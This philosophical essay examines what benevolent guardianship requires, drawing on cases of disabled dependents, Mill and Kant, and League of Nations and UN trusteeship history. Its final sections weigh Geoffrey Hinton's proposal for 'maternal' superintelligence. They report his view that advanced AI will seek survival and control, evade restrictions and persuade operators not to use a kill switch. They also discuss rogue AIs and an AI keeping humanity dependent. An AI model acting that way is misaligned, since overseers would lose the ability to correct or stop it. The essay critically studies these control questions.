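Francione mainly objects to creating dependents, so he and a devoted dog owner could agree about how to treat the dog she already has. Neither he nor Donaldson and Kymlicka ask her to turn it into a different sort of creature. Eze Paez and Pablo Magaña come closer to asking that, with a democratic argument for *uplifting* animals, which means raising their mental abilities toward human ones. They argue, roughly, that if animals ought to have a say in how a society governs them, we have a reason to make them able to use it. Human representatives can speak for cows, but cows can't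 object when they are misrepresented.

Suppose a vet offered a safe treatment that would let a dog grow into a person, able to talk and plan its life. Would a loving owner who refused it lack benevolence?

Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum's theory suggests she wouldn't. The theory is meant to explain why a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar abilities. *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status* (Timmerman and Fischer, 2019) sets out Jaworska and Tannenbaum's answer, which is that a baby can take part in a relationship whose purpose is to raise it into a *self-standing person*, someone with the sophisticated mental abilities of a typical adult. Parents of a severely disabled child can't reasonably expect to reach that goal, but they can use it as a standard for finding the next-best thing. For example, a father whose daughter will never talk might teach her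 to point at pictures. A dog doesn't need to become a person to flourish as a dog, so its owner has no reason to use that standard.

The theory therefore needs to explain what it takes for a particular creature to flourish. Jaworska and Tannenbaum consider judging this by what is good for normal members of its species, or by the highest abilities its genes have ever given it the potential to develop. Timmerman and Fischer argue against both. They imagine Anomaly, a girl born to human parents with a mutation that technically makes her a member of a new species. She looks human, but her mind will never develop beyond a two-year-old's. If species sets the standard, her parents have less reason to raise her toward personhood than the parents of a human child with the same abilities, which seems absurd.

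One objection to the appeal to genetic potential is a thought experiment about a puppy named Briefly. A scientist edits the puppy's genes so that he could become a person, then reverses the edit the same day. The puppy grows up to be an ordinary dog. It's hard to believe that the temporary edit permanently changed what he is owed.

These cases are a bigger problem for the theory of moral status than for the dog owner. She can appeal to the dog's own interests without mentioning its species. It wants walks, food and company, and it isn't frustrated by being unable to vote. The treatment would also change the dog so much that it's unclear whether it would benefit the dog or replace it with someone else. Curing a dog's blindness is different because the same dog would then do more of what it already tries to do.

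She may still be wrong to refuse. If the dog would survive the change and gain a far richer life, refusing would deny it a great good, and its present contentment would be no better a defense than the residents' contentment in the house. But that depends on a disputed view of what is good for a dog. Someone who rejects that view, or is unsure about it, can still want the dog's good for its own sake. We have better reason to doubt an owner's benevolence if she never lets her dog stop to sniff anything.

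### What the claim becomes, and what it costs

The cases so far suggest an amended claim:

*A benevolent guardian wants the dependent to have as much self-direction and control over help as that dependent can have.*

The six-step argument already supported something close to this, since its fourth step said "as far as it can." Under this view, Peggy can stay for life, but she should still notice the leaf. Self-sufficiency matters when it gives the dependent more say, as it does for a healthy child. The guardian can also weigh self-direction against other goods, so a carer doesn't fail by giving Sesha her seizure medicine when she would rather not take it.

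If we judge care by how much autonomy the dependent can have, we have to know how much that is, but the guardian is often our main source of information about it. The disability researcher Jenny Morris, whom van der Weele quotes, met a young man who had been at a residential school since he was four. His parents, teachers and care staff all said he had no way of saying yes or no, and Morris saw no interaction between him and anyone else. After he left, she visited him at a day center and found him taking part in relationships with staff and other disabled young people. The new staff had begun by assuming that he had a right to communicate, and had looked for a way for him to do so.

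It's possible that nobody at the school was lying. The Stanford entry warns that even direct tests can miss unusual forms of thinking, especially in people who don't speak, and that the lack of some behavior is poor evidence of a lack of ability. But a guardian who preferred to keep a dependent helpless could say the same thing the school said.

We can see how much this excuse is worth by returning to the earlier example, where 90% of benevolent guardians and 30% of others promoted autonomy. A guardian who didn't had only a 0.125 probability of being benevolent. That assumed the dependent could become more autonomous. Now suppose observers believe there is a 90% chance that the dependent has already reached its limit, in which case no guardian would promote autonomy any further. They would then expect to see no such effort from 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) = 91% of benevolent guardians and 0.9 + (0.1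 × 0.7) = 97% of others. Starting again from even odds,

P(benevolent | does not promote) = 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.97) = 0.48.

The guardian has gone from looking very suspicious to looking almost as good as a stranger by persuading people that nothing more is possible, without having to do anything for the dependent.

A guardian can also make the excuse true, because someone who has never had a chance to choose may lose interest in choosing, and a person whom nobody answers may stop trying to communicate. Abuse is a danger too. In *Learning from my daughter*, published by Ethics of Care, the philosopher Robert Wilson points to recent sexual abuse and sterilization of people with cognitive disabilities, including some in institutions that were supposed to look after them.

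One precaution is to ask what the guardian has tried. A carer who has tested picture cards, switches and eye movements over several years has better grounds for saying that a man can't communicate than one who asked him a question and got no reply. Another, which van der Weele takes from the political theorist Laura Back, is to learn about a dependent's interests from as many sources as possible, not just the main carer. But the sources need to be independent of each other. Everyone around the young man agreed about him while he was at the school, and no one found out they were wrong until he went somewhere else.

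## Who decides when a dependent is ready

After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire, and promised to govern them for the good of the people who lived there. In the treaty, they described these peoples as "not yet able to stand by themselves," which implied that one day they would be. Few guardians have promised so publicly to make themselves unnecessary. They also had to report every year, so we can compare the promise with what they did.

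### Mill and Kant on leading-strings

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill defended ruling a people without its consent by comparing such rule to leading-strings, the straps parents used to hold up toddlers who were learning to walk. He ranked societies on a single scale from savage to civilized, and thought those near the bottom had to learn obedience and steady work before they could govern themselves. A despot might teach them this, but Mill accepted leading-strings only "as a means of gradually training the people to walk alone." He called rulers selfish usurpers if they didn't even aim at this.

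Mill also doubted that people could flourish for long under a good despot. He predicted that even a ruler with superhuman mental energy who managed everything honestly and well would make his subjects passive, because hardly anyone thinks about matters they can't influence. He thought such a ruler would do more damage in a fairly advanced country than a cruel one would, and that the mild rule of the emperor Augustus had left the Romans without the spirit to resist Tiberius. But if a despot really educated his subjects, he argued, they would sooner or later demand control of their own affairs. If Mill is right, people who never ask to run anything, like the residents of the house, have probably had little training from their ruler.

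Mill left the ruler to judge when the training was complete, though he saw the risks. He warned that foreign officials don't understand the country and tend to trust whoever is most submissive, and that European settlers have friends in Parliament while most of the people they exploit have none. He concluded that the best safeguard of good government is for rulers to answer to the people they govern. But he thought India wasn't ready for that, and recommended a permanent body of expert administrators, which the British government could inspect and veto but not run. His model was the East India Company. He was not a neutral judge of whether Indians still needed the Company's rule, because he had worked there for 35 years, until the British government took over its powers in 1858.

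The German philosopher Immanuel Kant had used the same image for the opposite purpose in "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784). He described guardians who make their "domesticated animals" docile, stop them from taking a single step without leading-strings, and then show them the danger of walking alone. Kant thought the danger was not so great, since people would learn to walk after a few falls. If a guardian prevents every fall, no one can find out who is able to walk, just as a teacher who always gives hints can't judge what a pupil has learned.

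In his 1793 essay *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right*, Kant called paternal government "the greatest conceivable despotism," even if the ruler is benevolent. Its subjects must rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all.

Kant was somewhat closer to Mill than this suggests. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues that Kant always accepted enlightened absolute monarchy, but as a stage that the monarch would end by starting a transition to self-government. On Taylor's reading, each step could serve the monarch's own short-term interests, so the transition wouldn't have to rely on the monarch's benevolence. But that also means a ruler who gives up power isn't necessarily benevolent.

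### How the League and the UN supervised guardians

The new system began with Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the League's founding treaty. The article made the welfare and development of these peoples "a sacred trust of civilization." The League entrusted each territory, or *mandate*, to a country called the *mandatory*.

The article set out three classes of mandate. According to the League of Nations, the A mandates were Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, and Palestine and Transjordan. The treaty provisionally recognized them as independent nations that would receive advice and assistance until they could stand alone. In the B mandates, which included Tanganyika and Togoland, the mandatory power ran the administration but had to prohibit abuses such as the slave trade. A mandatory power could govern a C mandate, such as South West Africa, as part of its own territory.

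Only the provision for A mandates mentioned an end point. The grounds for putting a territory in class C included its small population and its location next to the mandatory power, which have nothing to do with its people's ability to govern themselves.

The Permanent Mandates Commission examined annual reports from the mandatory powers and advised the Council of the League of Nations. People in the territories could petition the Commission, but had to submit their petitions through the government they were complaining about. The Commission never visited the territories.

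After 1945 the United Nations replaced mandates with trust territories. Article 76 of its Charter made progress toward "self-government or independence" an objective for all of them. But the article listed international peace and security first, and other articles let the administering country use a territory's facilities for defense. A Trusteeship Council examined reports, received petitions directly and sent missions to the territories. The Charter divided the Council's seats equally between countries that administered trust territories and countries that did not.

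### How a guardian can move the standard

In 1952 the UN General Assembly asked the administering countries to estimate when each territory would be ready for self-government or independence. Their next reports contained no estimates, according to the United Nations' *Article 76*, a record of how UN bodies applied the article in the mid-1950s. The Assembly asked again in 1953. In 1955 it voted 43 to 11 to express regret that the Trusteeship Council's report still lacked the section the Assembly had requested.

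In 1956 the Trusteeship Council considered a motion to invite the administering countries to report on when their territories would be ready for self-government. Supporters wanted the earliest possible date for each territory, partly to give its people hope. Opponents replied that nobody could objectively estimate when a people would be ready, and that schools, health and the economy mattered as much as elections. The vote tied 7 to 7, a second vote also tied, and the motion failed. The tally doesn't show how each country voted, but a tie would be expected if the countries that stood to lose territories all voted together.

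The opponents' argument was not silly, since readiness is hard to predict. But even a guardian who estimates it honestly may choose the wrong moment to let go. Suppose the guardian thinks there is a probability *p* that its ward can manage alone. Letting go of an unready ward does harm *F*, and holding on to a ready one does harm *D*. Letting go does less expected harm when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

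If the harms of delay and failure are equally bad, a fair guardian lets go once *p* passes 0.5. A guardian that profits from staying might give the harm of delay only a ninth of its proper weight, and would then let go only once *p* passes 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9. One that is eager to leave, and gives the harm of failure a ninth of its proper weight, lets go once *p* passes 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show how all three guardians could agree that *p* is 0.6 for the same ward and still disagree about whether it is ready.

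Guardians can also keep *p* low. In one territory, two appointed members represented the indigenous people on the legislative council. The administration told the Trusteeship Council that the only obstacle to appointing more was a shortage of competent people. But it barred its own employees from membership, and in a territory with few schools and few other employers, that must have ruled out many of the best-educated candidates. The Trusteeship Council asked it to reconsider the ban.

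Outside judges can be too cautious as well. A UN mission that visited East Africa in 1954 estimated, with one member dissenting, that Tanganyika could govern itself within 20 years and Ruanda-Urundi within 25. The governments in charge objected that there wasn't enough evidence for any time limit. Both territories were independent by the middle of 1962, Ruanda-Urundi as two countries, Rwanda and Burundi. Tanganyika's transition was peaceful, but Rwanda's followed years of ethnic violence, so the early dates alone don't prove that the mission had underestimated how ready each territory was.

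### Four guardians and their wards

| Territory | Guardian | End date set in advance | Independence | Years under supervision or in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Britain | 1932, promised in the late 1920s | 1932 | 12 |
| Somaliland | Italy | 1960, in the trusteeship agreement | 1960 | 10 |
| South West Africa (Namibia) | South Africa | None | 1990 | 69 |
| Palau | Japan, then the United States | None | 1994 | 74 |

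In 1931 a British official tried to persuade a skeptical Permanent Mandates Commission that Iraq, Britain's own ward, was ready to leave its mandate. Bentwich (1933), in *The Termination of the A Mandates*, called this a remarkable spectacle. Britain had been reducing its role for years, in what looks a lot like fading. The number of British and Indian officers in the administration fell from 2,883 in 1920 to 182 in 1931, and in 1930 the High Commissioner commented on only 9% of the Iraqi ministers' resolutions.

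The Commission drew up five tests for ending a mandate. The territory needed a stable government, the ability to defend its independence, peace throughout the country, enough money for ordinary expenses, and fair courts. Established states didn't have to pass these tests. China, a League member, would have failed the second in September 1931, when Japan invaded Manchuria. The Commission also wanted guarantees, some to protect minorities and others to protect foreigners' legal privileges and the mandatory's financial arrangements.

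If a mandatory power wanted to leave, the Commission could tell it to wait, but the Commission didn't claim the authority to end a mandate against that power's wishes. Its vice-president thought the League could end a mandate only if the mandatory power asked. Lord Lugard, a former colonial governor and the Commission's British member, held that only the mandatory power could judge whether the new state had the ability and the right spirit. The members agreed that the mandatory power's opinion must carry the most weight.

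Britain had reasons to leave Iraq. In 1925 the League had extended Britain's treaty with Iraq by 25 years, to end early if Iraq joined the League, but Iraqis kept objecting to British control. In 1927 Britain promised to support Iraq's membership in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress, and in 1929 it dropped the condition. Britain kept air bases and a share in controlling the railways for a time. According to the Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, a summary of a talk by the historian Susan Pedersen, the arrangement preserved Britain's military rights and economic concessions and spared it further international scrutiny. Iraq was the only one of 14 mandates to become an independent state under the League.

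In August 1933, less than a year after independence, Iraqi forces massacred Assyrian Christians around the town of Simele. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to a few thousand. The Assyrians had petitioned the League for protection, and the Commission had worried about them. A guardian with an interest in leaving can therefore judge a dependent's readiness as poorly as one with an interest in staying, and the people harmed by the mistake may be a minority among the wards.

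The trusteeship agreement for Somaliland required Italy to make the territory independent within ten years. In 1956 Italy told the Trusteeship Council that the new state probably couldn't balance its budget after 1960 and would need 4 to 5 million dollars a year from outside for some time. Somaliland would therefore have failed the old Commission's financial test, and it had no agreed border with Ethiopia.

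Without a deadline, either problem could have become a reason to wait. Instead, the approaching date led UN members to discuss the territory "with some urgency." The World Bank, which had at first said it was too busy, sent experts that spring. The territory became independent in July 1960, five months early, and joined the former British Somaliland to form Somalia.

Somalia's president lost an election in 1967 and stepped down peacefully, but the army seized power two years later and the state collapsed in 1991. Ten years may have been too short to prepare the country for independence, but 31 years of later history, including a long dictatorship and a disastrous war with Ethiopia, make it hard to blame the deadline for the collapse. The case is stronger evidence that a fixed date makes a guardian leave than that it leaves the dependent well prepared.

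The UN Charter left later agreements to settle which mandates would become trust territories, and South Africa refused to make one for South West Africa. Instead it asked to annex the territory, stopped sending reports, and extended apartheid there. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa still had to accept international supervision. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and in 1971 the court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal. South Africa could ignore these outside judgments because nobody was willing to force it out, and it stayed until 1990, after a long guerrilla war.

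The United States administered Palau as part of the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands. Because the territory was a "strategic area," it was overseen by the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. When people petitioned against nuclear tests in the islands in 1956, the Trusteeship Council noted the American position that more tests were necessary for international peace and security. The United States gave no estimate of when the territory would be ready.

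Palau's constitution later restricted nuclear weapons. The agreement that would end the trusteeship gave the United States military rights that conflicted with this restriction, so it needed the support of 75% of voters. It repeatedly won a majority but fell short of 75%, and it passed only after Palau lowered the requirement to a simple majority. Palau became independent in October 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Trusteeship Council*, Palau was the last trust territory, and it joined the UN that December. The dispute that delayed independence was about weapons and had little to do with whether about 16,000 Palauans could run their islands.

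### Asking the wards

In 1954 Britain proposed to end its trusteeship over its part of Togoland, in West Africa, by joining it to the neighboring Gold Coast, arguing that the territory was too small and poor to stand alone. The General Assembly's committee on trusteeship heard from 13 local groups and parties. Some people wanted to unite with French Togoland instead, and several delegations complained that India's draft resolution seemed to favor the British plan. India rewrote it to leave open independence, either kind of union, or some other arrangement. The Assembly adopted the new text with no votes against and sent a special mission. In a UN-supervised vote in 1956, 58% chose union with the Gold Coast, which became independent as Ghana the following year.

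This time the wards themselves voted for the outcome the guardian wanted. But the votes were counted across the whole territory, so many in the south who had wanted to stay separate had to join Ghana anyway.

In 1956, France held a referendum in French Togoland and reported that most voters had chosen autonomy under France. The UN had not supervised the vote and declined to end the trusteeship based on the result. When the UN supervised an election there in 1958, the party that wanted independence won. Voters were deciding different questions, and opponents of the French plan had boycotted the referendum, so the different results don't prove that anyone miscounted. But they are a good reason not to rely solely on a guardian's report of what its wards want.

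A guardian can also silence the people who would speak for its wards. After deadly riots in the French Cameroons in 1955, France dissolved the organizations it blamed, including the main party campaigning for independence. The Trusteeship Council expressed regret but could only hope that normal political life would return.

### Did the safeguards cause independence?

This supervision covered only a small part of the colonial world. Under Chapter XI of the UN Charter, the rulers of other colonies accepted a "sacred trust" to develop self-government but didn't have to accept regular visiting missions. Nigeria and Senegal, which were not under this supervision, still became independent in 1960, the same year as Togo, Cameroon and Somalia. Nationalist movements and the rising cost of keeping colonies probably did more to end colonial rule than the Trusteeship Council.

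Supervision may still have helped indirectly. League officials could rarely order a guardian to do anything, but they made it explain itself in public. Annual reports gave critics something to quote, and petitioners had somewhere to send their complaints. The introduction to *Booked*, Shenk's interview with Pedersen about her history of the mandates, credits her with showing how League officials helped to destroy the imperial order they had set out to protect.

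Of the three main safeguards, a date set in advance has the clearest record, because Italy left on time even though it could easily have argued for a delay. Outside judges did better when they could consult the wards directly, as in Togoland, than when they relied on the guardian's reports. None of the safeguards worked against a guardian who refused to accept them.

### Refusing to wait for readiness

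By 1960 most members of the UN General Assembly no longer accepted tests of readiness for independence. The *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), also known as Resolution 1514, states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence." It calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories, without conditions. The Assembly adopted it by 89 votes to 0, with nine abstentions, including those of Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States.

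One defense of this is that if guardians keep misusing a test, abolishing it may be safer than trying to improve it. But the Assembly also declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and a right of this kind doesn't lapse because someone else could do a better job. On that view, the earlier calculation with *p* is a mistake from the start, because it treats a people's freedom as one consideration to weigh against others.

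The former Belgian Congo was the obvious objection to granting independence before a colony was judged ready. It had become independent in June 1960 with a few dozen university graduates at most, and within days the army mutinied and the rich province of Katanga declared its secession. But Belgium had controlled Congolese education for half a century, and Belgian troops and companies backed Katanga. Waiting longer would have left Belgium in charge of the preparations. It would have been better for Belgium to start training people decades earlier, which an independence date set in 1930 might have forced it to do.

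The right also had limits, because the Assembly condemned any attempt to disrupt a country's national unity. The wards could choose independence, but they usually had to accept the borders their guardians had drawn.

### When the gap is real

The peoples under mandate were as capable as the people who ruled them. Baghdad had courts, schools and tax collectors long before Britain arrived. Many territories lacked trained officials and money, but people can acquire both, and colonial governments had often kept the senior posts and the profits for themselves. The differences that Mill and the drafters of the Covenant took for stages of human development were mostly differences in wealth, weapons and schooling. The history of trusteeship is therefore good evidence of how guardians abuse a claim that their wards are immature, but much weaker evidence of how a guardian should act when the claim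 is true.

The law makes a daughter an adult at 18, whether or not her mother thinks she is ready. Some people are ready at 15 and others still aren't at 18, but almost everyone can manage at about that age, so a fixed birthday does less harm than leaving the decision to parents, who have a stake in the answer. Applying the same rule to Sesha Kittay would be cruel, because she would lose the care she needs on a date that has nothing to do with her abilities.

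The other two safeguards also become harder to use as the gap grows. The Togolanders who spoke at the UN understood Britain's proposal well, but a toddler can't say much about whether her upbringing is preparing her for adulthood. An outside judge must understand the guardian's reasons well enough to recognize the bad ones, and have enough power to make the guardian obey. South Africa, only a middling power, defied the UN for more than forty years.

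## Does the parent model fit a superintelligence and humanity?

The UN wanted yearly reports from Britain on Togoland, but nobody asks ordinary parents for yearly reports on their children, because we trust most parents to care. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants AI developers to build a superintelligence that deserves the same trust because it cares for people as a mother cares for her baby.

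### Mothers instead of assistants

Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton argued any smart AI agent will soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. In his view, people won't be able to keep such a system submissive, because it will be much smarter than they are and will find ways around their restrictions. He thought they will be safe only if it cares about them. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby."

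Hinton also said that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants. "An assistant is someone you can fire," he said, according to *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology “Motherly Instincts”*. "You can't fire your mother, thankfully." In April 2026, Boran (2026) quoted the line to attack it in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*.

Hinton gave a fuller version in an interview later in 2025, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said a great deal of evolution went into making mothers look after their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind, and she really does care. Developers would have to build similar care into AI. A superintelligence could rewrite its own code to delete its concern for us, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most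 mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know it would be bad for the baby.

Hinton kept repeating the proposal in 2026. In Toronto in April, he showed a slide about wanting humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential," according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far." In New York the next month, he complained that companies were racing to make AI smarter while hardly anyone worked on making it care about us, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. In Tenerife in October, he again proposed a mother rather than an obedient assistant as the model for AI, according to Magdaleno (2026) in *KI als Mutter*.

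A baby has less control over its mother than Hinton's phrase suggests. It can steer her help a little by crying, but she decides what the crying means, and it can't refuse a bath or dismiss her. In Las Vegas, Hinton warned that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy, which loving mothers also do. The paralyzed lawyer is safe from a bad assistant because she can hire another one, whereas Hinton's babies would have to rely entirely on what their guardian wants.

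### A parent who expects the child to grow

*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have*, a short essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a different kind of parent. The essay first considers comparing a superintelligence to an oracle or a genie, but raises the concern that either might go along with a malicious or badly informed request, whereas a parent can refuse. This parent also aims for the child's autonomy. It gives support and slowly removes it, lets the child make small mistakes in a protected setting, and respects values that differ from its own. People would hand over some power, keep "crucial agency," and gain more of it as civilization matures.

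The LessWrong writer rejects casting humanity as the parent and AI as the child because children take their parents' place, so the comparison makes humanity's replacement sound natural. The writer knows that many people would cast the roles this way. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, for instance, the psychologist Gopnik suggests that we look to the people who raise children for help in giving robots goals that fit ours. Hinton himself has used a darker version, comparing AI to a cute tiger cub that might want to kill its owner once it grows up, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*.

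The essay is, in its own words, "riffing," and it doesn't explain how anyone would measure a civilization's maturity. But the child in it is expected to grow up, while Hinton's model mostly stops at infancy. Fromm thought infancy was the worst stage at which to judge a mother's love, and Lewis thought maternal instinct wants only the good that the mother herself can give. An AI with only that instinct could care for us the way Mrs Fidget cared for her family, but very competently. By Hinton's argument about self-modification, an AI that wanted us to remain happy babies would refuse to become one that wanted us to grow up, because it would think the change was bad for us.

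Hinton leaves some room for growth. He told TMTPost that a mother still wants her disabled child to do the best it can, even if the child will never be as smart as she is. This remark and the slide about "limited potential" come close to the amended claim that a benevolent guardian wants the dependent to be as self-directed as it can be. But the guardian would probably be the one to judge how limited our potential is.

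### What the critics say

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, seemed to agree with Hinton. He called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI," according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*. In LeCun's design, a system can act only to complete objectives people give it, within guardrails its developers build into its architecture. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of these guardrails, including empathy, subservience to humans and simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun compares them to the instincts that evolution gave animals. He adds that parental instincts also lead people to nurture helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

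But a mother doesn't take her objectives from the baby. LeCun is describing a kind-hearted assistant, which Hinton thinks we won't be able to control. If developers can make something much smarter than themselves keep obeying them, nobody needs an AI mother, but otherwise empathy is the only safeguard left.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his was "the wrong way to frame it." She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. She and Hinton shared a stage at the same conference a year later. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that she called AI a tool and said, about its effect on jobs, that taking away people's agency makes the problem worse.

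Li's objection fits the claim about benevolence well, since the babies in Hinton's model are safe and have no say. But it doesn't answer Hinton's question of what would protect us from an AI that has its own goals and is better than we are at getting its way. If AI remains a tool, people can stop using it and don't need it to love them. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, suggested collaborative relationships between people and AI, but if the AI were that much more capable, people would still depend on its goodwill.

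Boran summarizes the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. On this view, a machine can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave once its incentives change. Lichtenberg reports a stronger claim from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who says that language models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings would say, and aren't beings themselves.

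Our definition of benevolence doesn't require hormones, so Thagard's point about chemistry doesn't rule out a benevolent machine unless wanting itself depends on a body. His point about incentives is more worrying. As long as caring requires no sacrifice from the machine, observers can't easily tell real care from an imitation. By the time it does require sacrifice, people may no longer be able to do much if the care turns out to be imitated.

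Other critics object to using a mother as the model. Boran calls the picture sexist, though not necessarily on purpose, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She would rather have governance and accountability for the few companies that build AI. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Many women don't feel an immediate connection with their newborns, and researchers continue to find that mothers often learn to bond over time.

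If parents come to love a child partly by looking after it, evolution didn't produce a finished mechanism for engineers to copy. Hinton could reply that he only needs something that reliably makes parents care, whether they are born with it or learn it. The word "mother" adds little to that argument, and the LessWrong essay works well with "parent."

### Five things families can rely on

Parents' good intentions protect children, but so do five ordinary facts about families that help limit parents' power or push them to let go. Most of these facts would not put the same pressure on a superintelligence.

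Children mature by a process their parents didn't design. A father can delay his daughter's independence, but he can't cancel puberty, and by 14 she will be telling him things about herself that he never taught her. Each human child will still mature this way, but humanity as a whole has no such timetable, and nothing guarantees that it will become more able while a superintelligence waits. People have gained new abilities mostly through science and education, which they ran themselves. If a superintelligence took these over, it would be designing humanity's growth and could steer it toward whatever result it preferred.

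Parents also know what an adult looks like, because they have met thousands of adults and were once children themselves. A mother whose five-year-old can't tie his shoes knows he will be fine. Nobody has watched a civilization grow up alongside a superintelligence. Hinton told TMTPost that we have never dealt with anything like this and that everyone is guessing. The governments that ran mandates could compare their wards with existing states, and some still changed the standard those wards had to meet.

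We do know the adult state in one sense, because we are in it. People already feed themselves, settle disputes and vote governments out. A benevolent superintelligence would therefore have to preserve our abilities before it tried to develop new ones. An old man who moves in with his capable daughter may be a better comparison than a baby. He ran a household for fifty years, and she could erode that ability within two years by doing everything for him.

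Threshold competence is enough for a grown child because her parents don't run the world she lives in. The physicist's daughter does well with her bakery because her suppliers and customers are about as able as she is. Humanity is in a similar position today, since it manages without a superintelligence. That might change in the future Hinton expects, where only caring AIs can protect us from rogue ones. People there could be good at farming and mending roofs and still need a guardian to keep them safe.

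A parent's legal power ends when the child reaches adulthood, and until then teachers, relatives and courts can step in. A superintelligence would face no similar limits unless people set them up beforehand. Hinton doesn't think a kill switch would work, because the AI could talk the person in charge out of using it, for example by explaining that the electricity would fail and people would starve. He hopes instead that the other AI mothers would restrain a rogue one.

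How well this works depends on how different the mothers are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five mothers, each with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw in its goals, and that three sound ones are enough to restrain the rest. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least three are sound is about 99%. If all five are copies of one model and share its flaws, that chance is only 90%. Even with independent flaws, the mothers would check one another by their own standards, without any input from the babies.

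Finally, parents die, and many need their children's help before they do, so even a selfish parent has a reason to raise someone capable. A superintelligence could run from backups for as long as its hardware lasted, and it wouldn't need anyone to care for it as it aged. Under the sheltering formula, a guardian who will never leave should correct every mistake forever, unless it values autonomy for its own sake. A superintelligence could prepare us for its own breakdown as a precaution, but it wouldn't have to.

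Ordinary parents can raise independent children without being especially wise or selfless, because circumstances push them to let go. A superintelligence would have to let humanity become independent mostly because it wanted to.

### Does the child have to catch up?

The parent model assumes only that the child can reach threshold competence. As the baker example shows, the child need not become the parent's equal. If a superintelligence left our surroundings roughly as they are, people could remain far less capable than it and still be able to live without it.

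The physicist can't change tenancy law or the price of flour, but a superintelligence might change both and make things harder for the baker, perhaps without meaning to.

A superintelligence would not weaken a woman's ability to bake, because baking doesn't depend on how clever anyone else is. But some of what she does is competitive, and how skilled she needs to be then depends on the other side. She can argue with her landlord because he is about as good at arguing as she is. If a superintelligence drafts his lease, she will probably need another superintelligence to read it for her.

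A simple model shows how the need for parity can come back. Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale. Let *h* be a person's ability, *b* the ability she needs in surroundings made by and for people, and *g* the guardian's ability. Let *k* be the share of her life in which she has to match the guardian, or someone using its help. If the ability she needs overall is a weighted average, it is

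*T* = (1 − *k*) × *b* + *k* × *g*.

She can manage as long as *h* is at least *T*. When the guardian's ability is greater than *b*, this means that

*k* ≤ (*h* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

Take a fairly capable person with *h* = 10 in a world where people need *b* = 6.

| Guardian's ability (*g*) | Largest share of life in which she can afford to have to match it (*k*) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 29% |
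| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

If she has to match the guardian everywhere, *k* is 1 and *T* equals *g*, so she copes only if she is at least as able as the guardian. Otherwise, the more able the guardian is, the smaller the part of her life in which she can compete with it and still cope. Real ability isn't one number, and a person who loses every argument about her lease may still keep her shop, but this inverse relationship doesn't depend on the exact formula.

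The parent model leaves out the possibility that a guardian could make life easier for its dependents. A toddler can use a phone that took thousands of engineers to build. A benevolent superintelligence could write leases in plain words and make sure nobody needed a credit history to rent a room. But the toddler can't repair the phone or tell how it affects her, and life would stay easy only while the guardian kept it that way. Lasting inequality lets the guardian decide whether parity is necessary, which a human parent can't do.

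### A world kept at human scale

One reply is to keep *k* small on purpose. Lichtenberg reports Hinton's prediction that nobody will ever beat AI at chess again, yet people still hold chess tournaments, because the organizers ban computers. A town could likewise ban AI from its courts, elections and markets. Its people would argue their own cases before human judges, and the ability they needed would stay at a human level however capable the superintelligence became elsewhere. The LessWrong essay similarly praises protected environments where children can make small mistakes.

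But a town that keeps out superintelligent help sounds like a managed playground. The children climb real ladders and settle real quarrels, but adults chose the equipment, built the fence and will call them in at dusk. Someone would also have to enforce the town's ban, because one person who smuggled in a superintelligent lawyer could win every case. A chess organizer can search a player for a hidden phone, but the townspeople probably couldn't detect a superintelligence that was trying to hide, so they would need another superintelligence to keep it out.

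This objection is serious, but not every protected life is only a game. Iceland has no army and relies on its NATO allies for defense, yet nobody thinks its elections are make-believe. Icelanders chose the alliance, know roughly what it protects them from, and can leave it, and their allies don't design their towns.

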